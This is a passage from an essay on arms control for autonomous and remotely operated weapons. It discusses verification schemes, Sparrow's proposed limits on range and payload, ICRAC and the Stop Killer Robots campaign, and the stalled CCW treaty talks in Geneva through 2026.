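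Simulation has limits, which helps inspectors a little. Bondar reports that recognition software constantly needs new battlefield data as enemies change how they evade it. But a state can collect this data with ordinary piloted drones, which a ban on autonomy would not forbid.

Sometimes a drone's hardware does show that it operates without remote control. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reported that in July 2026 a Ukrainian specialist examined a Russian Molniya attack drone that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. A rule requiring every armed drone to have a working control link would prohibit such a weapon, but not the drone in the example, which keeps its radio. A missing antenna also does not prove that a drone chooses its targets, since a person may have chosen one before launch.

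### Chemical weapons and other precedents

Sparrow responds to the dual-use problem by noting that agreements on chemical and biological weapons face similar difficulties and manage them "to some extent at least". The comparison only partly helps. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so a factory can keep making a chemical that industry needs. Its inspectors can take samples and look for chemicals that should not be there, whereas a drone restored to its old software may leave nothing comparable to find. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for agreeing to a ban, but it has no inspectorate and so doesn't show how to check compliance.

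Some bans work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, mention those on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body, which states regularly respect. Wallach, who also favours a ban on autonomous weapons, is less encouraged by these examples. He argues in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that blinding lasers are fairly easy to define and that investigators can prove their use afterwards. But an army can add autonomy to almost any weapon, perhaps with a few lines of code, and whoever uses it will probably hide it, since a crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

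### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Altmann and Sparrow helped found in 2009. They accept that nobody can realistically verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and propose that states keep tamper-proof evidence that a person controlled each attack.

The operator and commander would each hold a physical key with an identifying code, and the weapon would not work without these keys. The control console would record what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this record, so it would not have to reveal military secrets after every attack.

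A sealed device on the console, which they call a "glass box" because its design would be public, would then compute a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed even one bit of the record. The box would store the hash with the time of the command. A similar box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired, and the console would send that box the hash immediately afterwards. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attacks.

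If another state had good evidence that an attack was autonomous, the organisation could ask for the full record and check it against the hash. Suppose the console logged the order to fire at 14:03:07. A shot at 14:03:08 would be consistent with human control, but that order could not have caused a shot at 14:03:06.

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal is a clever way to avoid the software problem, because inspectors never need to see the weapon's code. But it is only a conceptual sketch, and it has several weaknesses. One is that it can show that someone pressed a button, but it is much harder to show that the person exercised judgement. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of a commander doing so might look much the same as a video of someone approving whatever the computer suggests.

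The war in Ukraine shows a more serious problem with the scheme, which assumes that the console can communicate with the weapon when it fires. If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has selected a tank, the drone will finish a legitimate attack without receiving the hash. Most small attack drones also blow themselves up, along with any box on board, which would leave only the console's record of the pilot's choice.

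The number of weapons would also make verification difficult. The treaty organisation would have to register every remotely operated weapon and periodically inspect its box. Ukraine produced roughly two million drones in 2024. Checking each of them once, at ten minutes per drone, would occupy about 167 inspectors for a year.

A state could also keep unregistered weapons without boxes. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which is difficult to hide. That may be true of a new class of autonomous submarine, but it is less convincing for small drones, since the reported test near Chasiv Yar remained out of public view for about two years. Investigators would also examine an attack only afterwards, so the scheme could not reassure a government that has minutes to decide whether an accidental attack is the start of a war.

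Gubrud and Altmann note that a complete ban on armed vehicles without crews would be much easier to verify. Most have no room for a crew, so inspectors could recognise them by sight. This is an advantage of including remotely operated weapons in the case for arms control, as Sparrow does. But such a ban would require armies to give up the weapons they now depend on most.

### A limit that a state declares for itself

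Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen preferred to begin with a US executive order rather than a treaty. As Altmann and colleagues summarise the proposal, the president would limit when American autonomous weapons could initiate lethal force. If other countries followed, the limit might become a principle of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. States could then treat autonomous killing as illegal without first negotiating a very difficult arms control agreement.

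Wallach made the idea more specific in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* in January 2013, urging President Obama to declare that a deliberate attack by a fully autonomous weapon violates the law of war. He later proposed that states first agree on the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, then work out the borderline cases. This approach keeps negotiations from stalling over a definition of autonomy.

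Wallach and Allen conceded that their plan centred on the United States and might not stop other countries from building the weapons. It also does not solve the software problem, because foreign governments could not check that American drones obeyed the order. But a president could adopt it without waiting for Russia or China, and a public commitment would give officers and engineers grounds to object if the government ignored it. The commitment would be hard to keep once a rival appeared to be gaining an advantage, which is the situation in which Work said the Pentagon would have to reconsider.

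## The limits Sparrow proposed and what became of them

Sparrow proposed four measures to limit robotic weapons without banning them altogether. He started with the one he thought most obvious and added weaker ones in case states refused it.

Sparrow first proposed limiting how far armed unmanned systems can travel and how long they can stay out, which would make them less useful for loitering. He admitted that range and endurance are a main reason militaries want these weapons. If states would not accept such limits, he proposed barring them from deploying armed unmanned systems within a certain distance of another country's territory in peacetime. "At the very least", he would cap the destructive power of the weapons that long-range systems carry, to make countries less exposed to a surprise attack. His last proposal, which he called more controversial, was to find some way to resist the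 development and deployment of autonomous weapons.

### Distance, firepower and numbers

Sparrow gave no figures. A government that wanted an hour's warning of a drone flying at 500 km/h would need its neighbours to keep their armed drones 500 km away. That might work over an ocean, but nearly all of South Korea lies within 500 km of North Korea, so South Korea could station almost no armed drones on its own soil. A 50 km zone would be easier to accept but would leave only six minutes to respond.

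The cap on destructive power does not limit how many drones a state can send. If each drone may carry 50 kg of explosives, 200 of them can still deliver ten tonnes. A cap on firepower therefore needs a cap on numbers too, which Sparrow did not propose.

These limits would still be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, because they depend less on software. Inspectors can estimate a drone's range and payload from its engine, fuel tank and wings. A country can also watch its own coast by radar, though radar will not show whether a drone is armed. Sparrow thought the difficulty of verifying software was a reason to negotiate early.

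The security scholar Armin Krishnan, writing about the same weapons in 2009, thought an outright ban would probably fail and might not be desirable. He preferred to ban particular offensive types of automatic weapon and make special provisions for defensive ones, which would spare ship-defence guns like Phalanx. The distinction is harder to apply to drones, because a drone that patrols a border to stop an invasion can also cross it to attack.

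### How the limits on drones dropped out

In September 2009, Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey at a meeting in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international discussion of an arms control regime, with the threshold of armed conflict as the first topic. The founders also wanted governments to consider limiting remotely operated weapons and banning autonomous weapons, nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robotic weapons in space.

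At an ICRAC workshop in Berlin in October 2010, a majority voted for a more detailed statement. Its 21 signatories wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons and to restrict the range, endurance, payload and number of remotely operated ones. They also wanted limits on armed systems below a minimum size, years before small drones dominated the fighting in Ukraine. Sparrow and Krishnan both signed. The statement was compatible with Krishnan's concern about defensive weapons, since it accepted that negotiators might make exceptions for long-established automation and for protecting people from immediate threats.

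Two years later, ICRAC and six other non-governmental organisations agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. According to its *Our first year of campaigning* (2013), the coalition launched in London in April 2013 with a call to ban fully autonomous weapons. It did not ask for limits on drones with human operators. ICRAC then revised its aims, which Sauer announced in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014). It now demanded a treaty against autonomous weapons, but for remotely operated ones it asked only that governments discuss "limitations, regulation and transparency".

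| Sparrow's proposal | ICRAC, 2009 | Berlin Statement, 2010 | Stop Killer Robots, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit range and mission length** | Discuss limits on range | Restrict both | Not included | Discuss unspecified limits |
| **Keep armed systems away from other states in peacetime** | Discuss limits on threatening deployments | No specific limit | Not included | Discuss unspecified limits |
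| **Cap destructive power** | Discuss limits on weapons carried | Restrict payload and numbers | Not included | Discuss unspecified limits |
| **Resist autonomous weapons** | Discuss a prohibition | Prohibit | Ban by treaty | Ban by treaty |

Human Rights Watch (2012), which coordinated the coalition, said campaigners left drones out because the main problem with drones was how governments used them, whereas the problem with fully autonomous weapons was the nature of the weapon. It had still often criticised drone strikes, for example as extrajudicial killings.

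This does not really answer Sparrow, because the risk of war that worried him does come from the drone itself, which has no crew to lose and can loiter. The distinction makes sense for Human Rights Watch's purpose, which was to identify weapons that are unfit to use against people.

There was also a tactical reason, which the ICRAC member who presented the first draft of the Berlin Statement explained in a personal essay, ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. Almost everyone he spoke to found the idea of machines deciding to kill abhorrent, and he thought this revulsion could be the "engine" of a global movement. He expected the principle to become the core of a convention that would naturally include ICRAC's broader goals. So far this has not happened. Few people feel the same revulsion at a drone with a range of 1,000 km instead of 300, and by 2013 many governments either owned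 armed drones or wanted them. When states agreed that November to open talks, most of them wanted to discuss autonomous weapons and leave out remotely operated drones.

### Export limits on long-range drones

The closest thing to Sparrow's proposed limits on range and payload is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which predates his article. The United States and six allies set up this informal arrangement in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members, now 35, normally refuse to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. This rule covers the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

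The regime shows that states can agree on numerical thresholds for range and payload. But it restricts only sales, so members may build as many long-range drones for themselves as they like. It does not stop the United States or Russia from keeping a drone loitering off another country's coast.

The United States has also loosened its own application of the rule. In July 2020, it stopped applying the strong presumption of refusal to large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, which includes the Reaper. In 2025, it began to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter jets. China, which is not a member, had been selling armed drones to countries that could not get American ones. Sparrow described this pressure in his case for arms control, since a country that holds back alone loses business and influence to one that does not.

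### How much the article mattered

The founders of ICRAC wrote in their 2013 editorial that they had met "after reading each other's papers". Altmann and colleagues describe a fairly direct route from there to the campaign. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached the founders early on and discussed their concerns with other organisations. Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and the two began working together. That October, they and the campaign's other founding organisations met in New York.

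Sparrow and his colleagues therefore helped start the campaign, but it is much harder to credit this article with helping to start it. Sharkey had already published on the dangers of autonomous weapons, and Sparrow cites him. Altmann had been writing about preventive arms control for new military technology since at least 2006. Some anti-landmine campaigners had turned their attention to war robots by March 2008, a year before the article appeared.

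ICRAC's founding statement matches Sparrow's article more closely than anything else that followed. It lists range, weapons carried and threatening deployments together, much as he had. But the same items could have come from Altmann, who later made his own detailed case for limits on remotely operated weapons.

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, and its case was quite different from Sparrow's. In a short statement of the argument, Human Rights Watch objected that fully autonomous weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, that they lacked human judgement, and that nobody would clearly be responsible for their crimes. The statement did not mention that robots might make war more likely. Sparrow had left discrimination and responsibility aside in 2009, so if one of his papers anticipated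 this case, it was the 2007 one on responsibility.

By then, other groups besides ICRAC were making the argument. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, noted at the time that the president of the Red Cross had raised the issue of autonomous weapons in September 2011 and that Moyes's organisation, Article 36, had called for a ban in April 2012. But it traced the proposal for an international norm to ICRAC's earlier meeting in Berlin.

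### Sparrow changes his ground

Sparrow later built a case against autonomous weapons that did not depend on the risk of war. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he still held that robotic weapons lower the threshold of conflict. But he pointed out that this objection applies to many ways of fighting from a distance, so it cannot show what is especially wrong with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow looked for the answer in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat enemies as people. On this view, a soldier who kills an enemy still stands in some relationship to him, and that relationship seems to be missing when a machine picks the target. But Sparrow raised the serious objection that the officer who launches the robot might have the relationship instead, just as an officer who launches a cruise missile does without knowing who it will hit.

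Sparrow replied that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet people recognise it as a grave insult to his humanity. If most people feel the same way about sending a robot to kill someone, sending one expresses disrespect, however accurate the robot is. Sparrow thought this justified a treaty, though he admitted that relying on convention made the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

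The newer argument is weaker in one respect, because it depends on conventions that can change. Soldiers in Ukraine already work with drones that finish an attack by themselves, and people may become less shocked by drones that also choose their targets. The 2009 argument avoids this problem, because a drone squadron off the coast leaves a government just as little time to think once people are used to it. But only the newer argument suited a campaign that wanted to single out autonomous weapons.

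### The talks in Geneva

Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. That focus makes it a natural forum for discussing whether a robot can tell a soldier from a civilian, but a poor one for discussing whether a weapon that can do so might still lead to more wars.

Eighty-seven countries attended the first meeting, held over four days in May 2014. Sharkey debated the technology with Arkin, the roboticist who thought robots might fight more lawfully than people. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban, while the United States spoke only of "appropriate" human involvement. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) declared that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its mission. He quoted its original points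 about the threshold of conflict and a ban on autonomous weapons, but left out the one about limits on drones.

The talks then went on for twelve years. Governments set up a formal group of experts and in 2019 agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to meet it. In October 2026, they proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, which would be a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer suggested a slower timetable of fifteen days in each of the next two years (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the CCW's conference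 in November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The CCW decides by consensus, however, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The Guardian reported that the attempt to open treaty negotiations collapsed early on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises the report). The parties agreed instead that by 2028 they would "elaborate" a possible accord, which need not contain legal obligations.

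Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. ABC News reported that both wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it might fall short.

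The seven states and their supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States would probably not join. By Sparrow's later argument, such a treaty could still be worthwhile because it would strengthen the convention that killing by machine is disrespectful. It would do much less to reduce the risk of war between rivals, since the states most likely to fly armed drones at one another would not be party to it.

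### Would the United States negotiate once its rivals caught up?

In 2009, Sparrow expected the United States to have little interest in negotiating while it was so far ahead. He thought other countries, including China and Russia, might challenge this lead within two or three decades, especially in unmanned systems, which they could build partly from commercial components. He expected exports from Israel, Britain and other European countries to spread the technology further. He thought American policymakers would find the problem urgent if a rival could fly something like a Predator around North America or keep an armed submersible off the coast.

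Sparrow was right about the technology, and if anything it came sooner than he predicted. Seventeen years later, Russia and Ukraine are fighting with more drones than anyone had in 2009, many of them built from the cheap components he had in mind. China makes and exports armed drones.

The expected change in American policy is much less clear, and the two-state game suggests why. The leading state does better while its rival has no robotic weapons than it would under mutual restraint. Once both deploy them, both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives the leading state a reason to want an agreement. But each side still has to trust or verify that the other will keep it. Until then, the leading state's best response to a rival's new weapons is to build more of its own.

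Altmann, by contrast, argued that a complete ban on new armed unmanned vehicles might appeal even to the leading powers while they were still ahead, if they took a long enough view of their interests. A state that expects to lose its lead can gain by halting the competition early. He accepted that such a ban was unlikely in the short to medium term, and the United States did not seek one.

Sparrow's specific test has not really happened either. The nearest case may be the Chinese balloon that drifted across North America for about a week in early 2023. It had no crew and no known weapons. The United States shot it down and postponed a visit to Beijing by its secretary of state, but the incident did not lead to talks about limiting unmanned aircraft. An armed drone waiting offshore might have a stronger effect.

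The best evidence for his forecast comes from American talks with China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

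In the same month that activists accused the United States of blocking stronger language in Geneva, it discussed human control with China, its strongest competitor. This fits Sparrow's reasoning, because a promise from China is worth more to the United States than promises from Austria or Panama, which have few such weapons to give up. But the reported agreement is vague enough to allow almost any weapon. A general who approves an operation is "involved" even if the drones choose every target. The agreement also would not keep either country's armed drones away from the other's coast.
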